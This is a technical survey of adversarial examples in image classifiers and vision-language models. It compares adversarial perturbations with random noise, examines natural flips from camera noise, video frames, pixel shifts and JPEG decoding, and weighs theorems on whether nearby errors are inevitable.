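In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial perturbations with random noise. Adversarial perturbations of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made their networks misclassify every handwritten digit. On one set of test digits, random noise of 0.06 raised the error rates of three networks only slightly, from 2.0–2.1% to 2.2–2.6%. Even Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, left accuracy at 51%.

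If random noise rarely hits a harmful direction, training on it should not make a network more resistant to such directions. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on maxout networks by attacking each one with FGSM at ε = 0.25.

| Training | Error rate on FGSM images |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% |
| With +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel | 86.2% |
| With a random amount between −ε and +ε added to each pixel | 90.4% |
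| With FGSM images (adversarial training) | 17.9% |

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that random noise fails because its average dot product with any fixed direction is zero. The noise often has no effect on the loss, and it often makes an image easier to classify. The adversarially trained network was tested on the kind of attack it had trained on, so its 17.9% error rate is weak evidence of how it would handle other attacks. But the results for the noise-trained networks show that training on many altered digits is not enough to resist the attack.

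Sutton and colleagues ran a larger comparison. For three sets of small images, they trained a separate network to distinguish each pair of classes. They also tested two ready-made ImageNet classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG19. They moved each correctly classified image along the gradient until the predicted class changed, and recorded the distance. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations of up to 2, 5 or 10 times that length, and counted the image as flipped if any of them changed the prediction. The figures below are for test images, and those for the small images are medians over several pairs of classes.

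| Images | Inputs | Attack succeeded | Flipped at 2× | Flipped at 5× | Flipped at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

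The percentages for random perturbations cover only the images for which an attack succeeded. On these images, random noise twice as long as the attack perturbation almost never changed the classifier's answer, even with 2,000 attempts. Noise ten times as long changed the answer for a large share of the small images but for few ImageNet photographs. This is consistent with the prediction that random noise becomes less effective as the number of inputs grows.

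But random flips were far more common than a flat boundary would allow. With noise ten times as long as the distance to the boundary, a CIFAR-10 image should flip at most once in ten million attempts. Two thousand attempts per image should then flip about one image in 5,000, but they flipped 41%. One likely reason is that the recorded distances were too long. Sutton and colleagues searched in a straight line along the gradient at the original image, so they may have missed a closer boundary in another direction. In one of their examples, an attack of length 1.94 made a network mistake a cat for an aeroplane, and 83 of 2,000 random perturbations ten times as long did the same. A flat boundary at a distance of 0.6 would produce that rate. Even the perturbations that failed were large. The failed one they show changed some pixel values by more than the full range from black to white.

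Sutton and colleagues also repeated the 2014 training experiment on CIFAR-10. For the network that distinguishes cars and birds, random changes of up to half the pixel range during training cut accuracy from 96.7% to 92.1% and raised the share of correctly classified test images that they could attack from 86% to 98%. For aeroplanes and cars, that share fell from 87% to 74%, but accuracy also fell, from 96.5% to 89.5%. In some cases, noise also increased the average length of a successful attack. They suspect that this increase is partly an illusion, because a less accurate network misclassifies the most fragile images even without an attack, which removes them from the average.

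### Rare pockets or broad regions?

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial images as "pockets" that random sampling is unlikely to find. They suggested that these pockets might nevertheless be dense, "much like the rational numbers", so that almost every photograph has an adversarial image close to it. There is a fraction between any two numbers, however close together they are, but a number picked at random from the number line has zero probability of being a fraction. This would explain how a network can do well on new photographs and still be so easy to fool.

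A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial images fill broad, continuous regions, so a perturbation only has to be large enough and have a positive dot product with the gradient of the loss. They also fed a maxout network 10,000 images of Gaussian noise, and it assigned 98% of them to some digit with more than 50% confidence. They concluded that networks of this kind behave sensibly only in a thin layer around the training data and that confident mistakes fill most of the remaining space. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, likewise find it implausible that a network would learn a boundary that resembles the pattern of fractions on the number line.

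Random noise can miss a region even when that region is broad. If the boundary is flat, the region on its far side is half of the entire space, and half of all random directions lead towards it. But almost all of these directions run nearly parallel to the boundary, so the image would have to travel hundreds of times its shortest distance to the boundary to cross it. The wrong region takes up a negligible share of the small volume that invisible noise can reach. The failure of noise is therefore not evidence that adversarial examples lie in small pockets.

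Sutton and colleagues give an example in which this resolves the puzzle of 2013 completely. Two classes of points fill two balls of radius 1, and the centres are 0.1 apart. The balls overlap almost entirely, and the classifier is a plane halfway between the centres. In three dimensions it would often be wrong. In 10,000 dimensions, however, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to the plane through its centre, so nearly every point is about 0.05 from the boundary and on the correct side. Their theorems give the following limits:

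- The classifier gets fewer than two points in a million wrong.
- At least 999,998 points in a million have a perturbation of length 0.1 or less that changes the answer.
- A random perturbation of length up to 0.1 leaves a randomly chosen point misclassified with a probability of at most about 3 in 100,000.

High accuracy, widespread vulnerability and resistance to noise thus occur together with the simplest possible boundary.

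Weak noise should restore the correct answer if an adversarial image sits in a tiny pocket, but make no difference if the image lies in a broad region well past the boundary. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) reports results for CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions. Weak noise did little to restore correct answers on attacked images. Stronger noise restored many of them, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only gradually. The weak-noise result counts against pockets as fine as the fractions on a line, but the results with stronger noise suggest that the attacked images had less room around them than the originals did.

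The broad-region picture can also hold without the linearity hypothesis from which Goodfellow and colleagues derived it, because a region can be broad without having a flat edge. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that hypothesis by calculating exactly where the linear pieces of a ReLU network begin and end along a line. The results contradicted it. The path from an image to its adversarial copy crossed many pieces, and FGSM directions tended to cross more of them than random directions did.

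### Natural disturbances are not random noise

The calculations so far assume that noise affects each pixel independently. This is roughly true of sensor noise, but many changes to photographs outside a laboratory affect pixels together. A cloud darkens the whole image, a shaking camera smears it along one direction, and JPEG compression alters it in blocks. Nobody chooses these changes to fool a classifier, but they may still partly align with the directions in which it is sensitive.

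A uniform change in brightness can affect a model more than random noise does, even if it isn't designed to fool the model. Suppose that a linear model's 150,528 weights all have the same size, and that 50.5% are positive and 49.5% negative. Because of this slight imbalance, raising every pixel value by ε changes the score by 1% of what the best possible attack would achieve, which is about four times the typical effect of random changes of the same size.

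Galloway and colleagues tested networks that had been adversarially trained with projected gradient descent. They added or subtracted the same amount at every pixel, which mostly changes the background colour. Over part of the range of shifts, these networks did worse than ordinary or well-regularised ones. The larger shifts were plainly visible and beyond what the training was meant to cover, but the example shows that a network can resist computed perturbations and still be sensitive to a simple change in brightness.

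Fawzi and colleagues study perturbations that are partly random and partly chosen. They restrict the perturbation to m dimensions picked at random and look for the most harmful one within them. The length needed to change the classification is then about √(n/m) times the margin. If m is 1% of n, that is ten times the margin, compared with 388 times for a single random direction. They note that a perturbation of that size may still be imperceptible. Accidental changes are not selected to be the most harmful, so the result overstates the danger from them. But blur and lighting do not alter an image in random directions either. They change edges and contrast, which a classifier has to use, so they may well alter the image in directions to which the classifier is sensitive.

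In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues computed perturbations against one digit classifier, enlarged them to 0.1 and tested them on a second network trained on an entirely separate set of digits. The second network's error rate was 43%, compared with 2.7% for Gaussian noise of the same size. The perturbations weren't chosen for that network, but they pointed partly in a direction to which it was also sensitive. An accidental change could also cause errors if it resembled something that many networks respond to.

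Comparisons of natural changes with noise point the same way, though less clearly. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), defocus blur reduced the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP and DINOv2, another large vision model, more than the other disturbances did. On photographs of food, Gaussian noise reduced accuracy by about five percentage points. Blur and noise can differ in strength as well as structure, so this doesn't prove that structure was the cause. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, tested a small vision-language model, which answers written questions about images. Shifting the image changed the model's answer in 6.2% of trials, and rotating it changed the answer in 12.2%. Shifts turned 694 correct answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into correct ones, as would happen if they moved images across nearby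 boundaries in both directions. A person comparing the pictures could see many of these changes to the images, so the results are evidence of oversensitivity, but not of sensitivity to imperceptible changes.

Small margins are a separate problem for the argument, because random noise can cross them, and an average can hide them. One of Szegedy and colleagues' networks made no errors on its training digits, and fooling it took an average distortion of 0.058, or a length of about 1.6. Gaussian noise of 0.3 should carry a digit across a flat boundary at that distance about once in 30 million attempts. The actual error rate was 5%, probably in large part because some digits were much closer to a boundary than the average.

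Sutton and colleagues study a case where most images are in that position. They cut a ball in half, assign each half to a different class and use the cut as the decision boundary. As the number of dimensions grows, typical points get closer to the cut, but random noise of a fixed length also moves them less towards or away from it. Both distances shrink at the same rate, so the chance that noise changes a point's class never falls to zero. For noise as long as the ball's radius, that chance approaches one in four. If any fixed gap separates the halves, the chance again falls exponentially as dimensions are added. High dimension protects an image from random noise only if the image's margin is large compared with σ, and that has to be measured on real images.

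## Do invisible changes flip classifications when nobody is attacking?

Invisible changes do flip classifications when nobody is attacking, though mostly on images that the classifier was already close to labelling differently. Researchers have recorded such flips from camera noise, neighbouring video frames, one-pixel shifts and file compression. Published rates range from under 1% of images to more than 60%, but the studies measured different things. Some searched for unstable images, others took the worst result of twenty tries, and in several a person could probably have seen the change.

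### A still camera and a still object

The most direct test is to film a motionless object with a fixed camera, so that little besides the camera's own noise differs between frames. Pedraza, Deniz and Bueno (2021), in *Really natural adversarial examples*, first did this with a microscope and a slide of diatoms, a kind of alga, which a neural network had to find and name. The network mistook one genus, *Cymbella*, for another, *Cocconeis*, in 33 of 90 frames (37%). The paper gives the error rate as 63%, which matches the 57 frames that the network got right.

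They then placed a ballpoint pen in front of a webcam and classified 100 frames with Xception, an ImageNet network that correctly classifies 79% of standard test photographs. By their count, Xception's top answer was "revolver" in 60% of the frames, although they also describe the frames as mostly "fountain pen". With a second webcam, nearly half the frames of a pen were misclassified.

None of these figures is a base rate, because Pedraza and colleagues watched the live output while they moved the object and started recording once the answer began to jump between classes. They also searched the microscope slide for suitable spots. In the formula Φ(−d/σ), they adjusted the scene until d, the distance to the decision boundary, was about as small as the noise, σ. If the boundary is flat, an error rate of 37% means that the noise-free image lies on the correct side by about a third of σ. At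 the pen's error rate of 60%, the noise-free image lies on the wrong side, so the misclassification looks like an ordinary mistake that noise sometimes corrected.

The noise is probably easier to see in the microscope frames than in the webcam frames. On a common index of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the webcam frames scored about 0.96 and the microscope frames 0.60. A score of 0.60 suggests that someone switching between two microscope frames might notice the grain, although Pedraza and colleagues call the differences visually inappreciable.

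The noise in the pen images was also larger than a deliberate perturbation. Frames differed by a Euclidean length of about 3.9, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed only 0.69. If noise of length 3.9 were independent from pixel to pixel, it would typically move the image only 0.0075 towards a given boundary. So either the boundary was much closer than 0.69 or the noise had some structure. The attack figure may well be inflated, since rounding the pixel values of an image this size to whole levels adds an error of about 0.6 by itself. Noise and attacks also led to some of the same wrong classes, such as "paddle", "projectile" and "speedboat", which suggests that both moved the image across the same nearby boundaries.

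Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, used an ordinary phone to take two photographs of a water bottle about a second apart, without touching the phone. The photographs look identical to the naked eye, but MobileNetV2, a small network for mobile devices, labelled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble". This shows that camera noise can change a network's answer when nobody is trying to fool it, but one pair of photographs doesn't show how often this happens.

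### Neighbouring frames of a video

Most real video contains some movement, so neighbouring frames differ by more than noise. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, chose one central frame from each of 3,139 videos and collected up to ten frames on either side, all within about 0.3 seconds. Four reviewers compared every neighbour with its central frame and discarded about 19% of the pairs, for reasons such as noticeable motion, a change in blur or a feature, such as a dog's face, that was visible in only one frame. The remaining pairs look nearly the same, but the reviewers were judging similarity, and a careful viewer could probably tell many of the frames apart.

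They ran 45 classifiers on two collections of such videos and scored each classifier on the worst frame of every set. Median accuracy was 16 points lower than on the central frames in one collection and 10 points lower in the other. The best classifier on the first collection fell from 84.8% to 70.2%, so about 17% of the videos whose central frame it got right had at least one neighbouring frame that it got wrong. Each video had roughly twenty neighbours, so the share of neighbouring frames it got wrong in those videos could be between just under 1% and 17%, depending on whether it missed one neighbour or nearly all of them in each affected video.

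Video compression doesn't seem to be the main cause. Compressed video stores some frames in full and others as changes to their neighbours. When Shankar and colleagues left out each type of frame in turn, the drop for that classifier was still between 10.2 and 14.4 points, compared with 14.6 for all frames. Extra training on noisy or JPEG-compressed images also hardly helped.

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, measured average rather than worst-case performance. They took video frames that a classifier got right and measured how often it also got a neighbouring frame right. Shankar and colleagues report that the best classifiers lost about 3% in accuracy in that experiment, over gaps of up to 0.3 seconds. Nobody had checked by eye that the frames looked alike, so some of that loss may come from fast movement.

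Gu and colleagues also compared these natural changes with the limits researchers set for attacks. Across 10,000 pairs of frames 66 milliseconds apart, the largest change to any pixel value averaged 213 out of 255, because a moving edge turns some dark pixels bright. Only 1.6% of the pairs stayed within a limit of ε = 16. Among pairs where the classifier went from right to wrong, the share was below 0.01%. So the classifier went from right to wrong on pairs within the limit less than 1/160 as often as on the average pair, or less than once in 5,000 if the average rate is 3%.

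That estimate is less certain than it looks. At a rate of 3%, 10,000 pairs would yield only about 300 flips. About five of those would be expected to fall within the limit if small changes were as likely to cause a flip as large ones, and the result could simply mean that none did. The result does support the view that natural changes like the panda's, tiny at every pixel, very rarely flip an answer. It doesn't show that people could see the other changes, since even a one-pixel movement can change pixel values by far more than ε = 16.

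### Shifting a picture by one pixel

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, studied the effect of a small shift on its own. They cut a random square out of each of 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, then moved the square one pixel diagonally and cut again. A person can't see the difference between the two cut-outs, apart from any sliver at the border. The top answer changed for 5% to 14% of the photographs, depending on the network. The researchers applied the same shift to every photograph without searching for a harmful one, so these are rates for a single try.

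In another test, they shrank each photograph to about 100 pixels and placed it on a black background of 224 × 224 pixels. Moving the photograph by one pixel changed the classifier's answer for up to 30% of the pictures. This rate is often cited as the result of the whole study, but few people feed a classifier small pictures with wide black borders. Both tests also count any change among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, even from one dog breed to a very similar one.

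The cause is partly that many layers in these networks keep only some of their responses, such as every second one, to reduce computation. A convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors at every position, but because of this skipping, shifting the picture can change which responses are kept, and so change the answer. Suppose a detector responds only when an ear is exactly at its centre. If the layer keeps the even positions, it keeps the response to an ear at pixel 10 but discards the response to the same ear at pixel 11. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks tested, the skipping across all layers amounts to a factor of 60 in each direction, so the responses are guaranteed to move with the picture, otherwise unchanged, for only one shift in 3,600.

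Training can make up for this, because networks see each training picture at many positions, but Azulay and Weiss found that it does so only for pictures that resemble the training set. When a photograph closely resembled some of the training images, such as a dog's face filling the centre of the frame, the chance of a flip was close to zero. For the least typical photographs it was around 30%, even with ordinary cut-outs. Blurring the responses before skipping some of them, a standard remedy in signal processing, still left a rate of about 15% for small pictures on a black background. A network for small images that skipped no positions never flipped, but skipping none takes too much computation for large images.

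Azulay and Weiss found the newer networks more sensitive in several tests. Gu and colleagues tested 24 networks and found that the more accurate ones were steadier under both small shifts and natural video changes. Gu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the black borders in Azulay and Weiss's test pictures, which made them unlike anything in training, whereas their own networks had trained on frames from the same kind of video used in the test. The two results are compatible if better networks are steadier only on pictures like those they trained on.

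### Phones, file formats and decoders

A photograph passes through a lot of software before it reaches a classifier. Cidon and colleagues tested how much this matters by mounting five phones in front of a screen in a dark room and showing each the same pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks. They classified the resulting photographs with MobileNetV2, and called a picture unstable if the network was right on at least one phone's photograph and clearly wrong on another's. Between 14% and 17% of pictures were unstable, although accuracy was similar on every phone, at 59% to 64%. The phones stood in slightly different places and processed colour differently, so a person could probably tell their photographs apart.

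They then isolated individual steps by processing the same raw photographs in different ways.

| Step that varied | Unstable pictures | Could a person see the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion of raw data by Photoshop or ImageMagick | 14.1% | Probably, as colour and contrast can differ |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF) | 9.7% | Hardly |
| JPEG quality (100, 85 or 50) | 7.6% | Hardly, at normal size |
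| Phone that opens an identical JPEG file | 0.64% | Almost certainly not |

The last row is the clearest evidence of a flip from an invisible change. Cidon and colleagues sent identical image files, which had not been chosen for their instability, to five phones, and two of the phones gave slightly different results from the other three. The cause was apparently the software that decodes JPEG files into pixels, because the decoded images were not identical and the disagreement disappeared with PNG files, which decode the same way everywhere.

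Accuracy hardly changed in most of these tests. It was 54.0%, 54.3% and 54.5% at the three JPEG qualities, even though the classifications of 7.6% of pictures changed between right and wrong. The compression corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. Checking only a system's average accuracy would therefore miss these changes, though they don't matter to someone who cares only about the number of mistakes.

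### Current vision-language models

Most of the studies so far used networks from before 2020, but recent work has turned to vision-language models. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) made pictures from a set of physics questions slightly lighter or darker, so that they looked almost the same as the originals. The answer changed for 9.6% of questions with GPT-5.5 and 21.7% with Claude Opus 4.8, both of which newer models have since replaced. On the original pictures, the two models were right 93.2% and 91.8% of the time. For two small open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the rates were 47.6% and 62.4%.

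These rates come from a search over several versions of each picture. Across the experiments, each search took 12.8 calls to the model on average. If the searches were about that long for GPT-5.5, fewer than one in a hundred exposure changes altered its answer.

Jung and colleagues also traced how the flips begin in the two open models. A vision-language model writes its reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among tokens by probability. In one case, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the same text for both versions of a robot scene until it wrote "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other, and the two texts ended in different predictions. The probabilities of the two most likely tokens differed by less than 0.3 at 93% of the points where two texts diverged, but at only 11.7% of other points. A long chain of reasoning contains many of these near-ties, so a tiny change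 in the image can change the prediction by changing the token chosen at just one of them.

*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests a fixed set of distortions, without searching for ones that cause errors. On general questions about images, mild distortions turned a right answer into a wrong one in 1.8% of cases and a wrong one into a right one in 1.1%, averaged over models. At high severity, the figures were 6.3% and 1.8%. So mild distortions, like JPEG compression, mostly change which answers are wrong, while strong ones add errors. Even the mild distortions may be visible. Changes that moved or resampled pixels did more harm than changes in brightness.

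The measured flip rate depends heavily on how flips are counted. In the small model that Wani and colleagues tested, a single shift changed 6.2% of answers, and resizing the image changed 7.9%. But 16.8% of images flipped under at least one of the shifts they tried, and 37.6% flipped under at least one change of any kind, including text written over the picture.

The newest models do much better on easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 136 groups of four closely related questions, more than half of them about images. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try. But on average they had only an 86% chance of getting all four questions in a group right on four tries each.

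This is little evidence about invisible changes. The related questions had visibly different names, wording or picture layouts, and sometimes a different right answer. The researchers had also selected questions that at least one model got wrong. The variation in answers to unchanged questions is more relevant here. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong on repeated tries. Claude Fable 5.2 gave a mix of right and wrong answers in four tries at the same question about 4% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 31% for the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

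Language models usually pick their words partly at random, which would explain much of this. This randomness also weakens the evidence from altered images. If a model gives two different answers to the same picture 4% of the time, a similar rate of flips after a slight change in exposure may have nothing to do with the exposure. To show that the change caused the flips, researchers have to test the unaltered picture several times as well, or switch off the randomness.

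### Near-ties, confident mistakes and hard photographs

A flip is least surprising when the classifier's top scores are close. If it gives "purse" 41% and "backpack" 40%, almost any disturbance can reverse the order, and the low confidence is a fair warning of that. Most recorded natural flips seem to be of this kind. Cidon and colleagues found that on unstable pictures the network's confidence was usually similar whether it was right or wrong, and not very high. The near-balance between answers gained and lost is also consistent with this.

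The panda is different because GoogLeNet ended up almost certain of a wrong class. A few natural cases come close. Cidon and colleagues mention a noticeable group of pictures on which the network was very confident with one phone and unsure with another. Shankar and colleagues show sharp changes in confidence between near-identical frames, and Azulay and Weiss show the same for one-pixel shifts, but both groups picked these examples as illustrations. On ordinary cut-outs, a one-pixel shift changed confidence in the top class by about 3 to 6 percentage points on average, so confidence can have changed by 50 points or more on at most about one image in nine. None of these studies reports how often an invisible natural change takes a classifier from confidently right to confidently wrong, which would most resemble an attack.

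Some photographs are hard to classify even when nothing has changed them. A classifier that calls a whistle a cup in every frame is wrong, but it isn't oversensitive. Pedraza and colleagues saw something close to this when they turned a whistle to an angle from which it looks like a cup. They compare the result to Hendrycks and colleagues' collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong. The recordings by Pedraza and colleagues probably show both difficulty and oversensitivity, since an odd angle brings the image close to the boundary between two classes and camera noise then moves it back and forth across that boundary.

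### When does a flip do harm?

A system that watches video can classify several frames and take the majority label. If each frame is wrong 3% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote of three frames is wrong about 0.3% of the time. At the microscope's error rate of 37%, a vote of nine frames would still be wrong 20% of the time, though a vote of 89 frames would be wrong less than 1% of the time. At 60%, voting increases the error rate, and a vote of nine frames would give "revolver" 73% of the time. Voting removes the flicker, but it gives the right answer only if that answer was already the most common one. It also helps less when errors come in runs, as they may when an object slowly turns.

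Taking more frames with the same phone doesn't correct for differences between phones, because each phone processes every picture in its own way. Further training can help. Cidon and colleagues trained MobileNetV2 on matching photographs from a Samsung phone and an iPhone, with a penalty whenever the network represented the two differently. The network's answers then differed between the phones on 3.9% of pictures, compared with 7.2% after ordinary further training. Counting the network as correct when the right answer was among its top three reduced instability by about 30%, which is useful for a search engine but not for a system that has to act on one answer.

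People catch some of the remaining errors. Anyone who sees a pen labeled "revolver" will ignore the label, and a system can send its low-confidence cases to a reviewer. This review works well for near-ties but misses the rare confident mistakes, because the system doesn't send them. It also fails if the reviewer can't judge the image. For example, telling the diatoms *Cymbella* and *Cocconeis* apart takes training, and the software is meant to save experts from doing it.

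The risk is greatest when a system classifies an object from a single picture and nobody looks at the picture again. Pedraza and colleagues note that people who classify images usually take one shot of each object, so an unlucky noise pattern would go unnoticed. The same is true when someone uploads a photograph once to an automatic service. A self-driving car records many frames but has little time to act on them, and Shankar and colleagues cite it as a system that needs predictions to be both reliable and fast. Waiting for nine frames of a 30-frame-per-second video takes about 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels more than 8 metres.

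### How often do flips happen?

The headline rates are easier to compare after adjusting for how many chances each image had to flip, so the last column below divides the share of unstable images by the number of comparisons. For the first five rows, this gives a minimum flip rate per comparison, because an unstable image may flip more than once. The exposure figure is a rough guide because it assumes a search of average length.

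| Change | Comparisons per image | Images with a flip | Flips per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different JPEG decoder | 1 | 0.64% | 0.64% |
| JPEG quality | 2 | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| File format | 3 | 9.7% | 3.2% |
| Different phone | 4 | 14–17% | 3.5–4.3% |
| Neighbouring video frame, best classifier | about 20 | 17% | 0.9% |
| Slight change in exposure, GPT-5.5 | about 13 | 9.6% | 0.7% |

A single one-pixel shift changes the classification 5% to 14% of the time, which is unusually often for a change that nobody can see. The rate is probably high partly because the images were random cut-outs, which often show only part of an object, and partly because ImageNet has many similar classes. For typical, well-framed photographs, the rate was close to zero.

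The phone and compression figures come from a small network that got 35% to 50% of the pictures wrong. A network that inaccurate has many images near its decision boundaries, so the same changes would probably flip fewer answers from a more accurate one. Even so, at a rate of 0.64%, 6,400 out of a million photographs would get a right or wrong answer depending on which phone opens the file. No comparable figure exists for camera noise alone, because the researchers who filmed still objects deliberately looked for scenes where the classification flickered.

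## Is a classifier that resists invisible changes more reliable on ordinary images?

Classifiers that resist invisible changes tend to do better on noisy and blurred images. They do little better on unusual photographs, do worse in dense fog or at very low contrast, and usually lose some accuracy on clean images.

Oversensitivity could matter without an attacker in two ways. It could share a cause with ordinary errors, so that classifiers fooled by smaller changes would also make more of these errors. Or it could itself cause ordinary errors, in which case training a classifier to be less sensitive should reduce them.

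### Errors in noise imply errors nearby

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that classifiers make mistakes on grainy pictures. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies of a photograph wrong, where each copy has fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the decision boundary is flat, the error rate is Φ(−d/σ), where d is the distance from the original photograph to the boundary. Since Φ(−2.33) is 1%, the boundary is 2.33σ away however many pixels the image has, whereas the typical length of the noise is σ√n, which grows with the number of inputs n.

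| Number of inputs | Distance to the boundary | Typical length of the noise | Noise length divided by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.33σ | 1.7σ | 0.7 |
| 3,072 (a 32 × 32 colour image) | 2.33σ | 55σ | 24 |
| 150,528 (a 224 × 224 colour image) | 2.33σ | 388σ | 167 |

With σ = 0.1, or about 25 levels on the 0–255 scale, anyone would see the noise as heavy grain, and the boundary is 0.23 away. A perturbation of that length, spread over a 224 × 224 colour image, typically changes each value by 0.15 of a level. So anyone who knew that a classifier failed on one grainy copy in a hundred could have predicted that it also had an invisible adversarial example.

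Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the prediction on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error, at distance d. Most images fell close to the line d = 2.33σ. An adversarially trained network departed from the line most, and its errors were farther away than the formula predicts.

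The formula can be far off for individual images. When noise of σ = 0.08 was added to a photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest image with that label is 0.246 away, and a search for one found it at 0.189. A search for any error found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. If the boundary with "indri" were flat, noise of σ = 0.08 would cross it 38% of the time.

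A theorem supports part of the argument for any shape of boundary. Among all regions that contain 1% of the noisy copies, one with a flat edge is farthest from the typical noisy copy. So if a classifier gets 1% of the copies wrong, at least half of them lie within 2.33σ of an error. The theorem doesn't limit the distance from the clean original to an error. Five networks that Ford and colleagues measured came close to the limit for noisy copies, which means that their errors were about as far from the typical noisy copy as their error rates in noise allow.

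On this account, adversarial examples and errors in noise both occur because the classifier's decision boundary is too close to the image. An attacker searches for a small change that crosses the boundary, while random noise sometimes crosses it by chance. Oversensitivity is then a symptom of a weakness that also causes errors without an attacker, at least when a camera produces strong noise.

Testing a classifier in Gaussian noise is better for finding weak defences than for confirming strong ones. Several published defences for ImageNet classifiers had seemed to work only because they disrupted the gradients that attacks rely on. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a test that takes little compute would have exposed them. But a good result in noise proves little. If a classifier made no errors on a million noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, a flat boundary would be at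 least about 0.45 away, which is only 0.3 of a level per pixel value. For the boundary to be two levels per pixel value away, the error rate in that noise would have to be about 1 in 10²⁰³.

Reducing errors on noisy images is also hard. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15. It classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of new images with the same level of noise.

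### Are nearby errors inevitable?

If every possible classifier had adversarial examples close to most images, we would learn little about a particular classifier's quality by finding them. Several theorems come close to showing that every classifier does have them, but they rely on assumptions that photographs probably violate.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, study an artificial task with a known right answer. Each point has 500 coordinates and lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The classifier has to say which sphere a point is on. They trained a network on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million more without finding an error. But when they searched along the inner sphere from random starting points, they found errors at an average distance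 of 0.18. The misclassified points were as valid as any in the training data, since they also lay on the sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the sphere were 1.25 apart.

They prove that on this task any classifier with an error rate μ on the inner sphere has an error within an average distance of about

−Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the number z for which Φ(z) = μ. With 500 coordinates, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance of at most about 0.10. An error rate of one in ten million allows only 0.23. The reason is again that a region of a high-dimensional sphere can be tiny and still pass close to almost every point.

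A simpler network shows how a classifier can be this accurate without having learned the task correctly. It multiplies the square of each coordinate by a learned weight, adds up the results, and compares the total with a threshold. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, it makes no errors if all 500 weights lie between 0.59 and 1. When it was trained on a million points, most of the weights were outside that range, but its estimated error rate was below one in ten billion. Weights that are too large and too small average out at a random point, but an attacker can prevent this by moving the point towards the coordinates with the worst weights. When the same network was trained on an unlimited supply of points, all its weights were within the range and it had no adversarial examples.

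The spheres are a special case because their points spread evenly in all directions. Images of digits vary far more in some directions than in others, and Gilmer and colleagues found that the limit for spheres doesn't apply to digits. They constructed a hypothetical error region that contains 1% of MNIST digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3. So the geometry of the digits would allow a classifier to be five times as resistant without being any more accurate on ordinary images.

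Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a theorem that covers even classifiers that make no ordinary errors. Images are points in a cube whose coordinates run from 0 to 1. The theorem applies to any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. Everything outside that class's region then fills at least half of the cube, and in high dimensions nearly every point is a short distance from any set that large. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, correct a misprint in the original formula. In the corrected version, a random image of the class is either misclassified or within Euclidean distance d of an adversarial example with a probability of at least

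1 − U·exp(−πd²)/(2πd)

U is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube, on a scale where a class spread evenly over the whole cube has a density of 1. For an evenly spread class, at least 99.3% of images are misclassified or have an adversarial example within a distance of 1. On a 224 × 224 colour image, a distance of 1 is a typical change of two-thirds of a level.

At a distance of 1, the formula gives a negative number, and so no information, once U exceeds 145. Photographs of any one class fill a tiny part of the cube, since almost every random choice of pixel values looks like static, so U is large. Suppose the images in a class used only half the range of each of the 150,528 values and were spread evenly within those limits. U would be 2 to the power of 150,528, and the theorem would guarantee nothing until the perturbation reached a length of about 182. A perturbation of that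 length typically changes each value by 120 levels, which is enough to ruin the picture.

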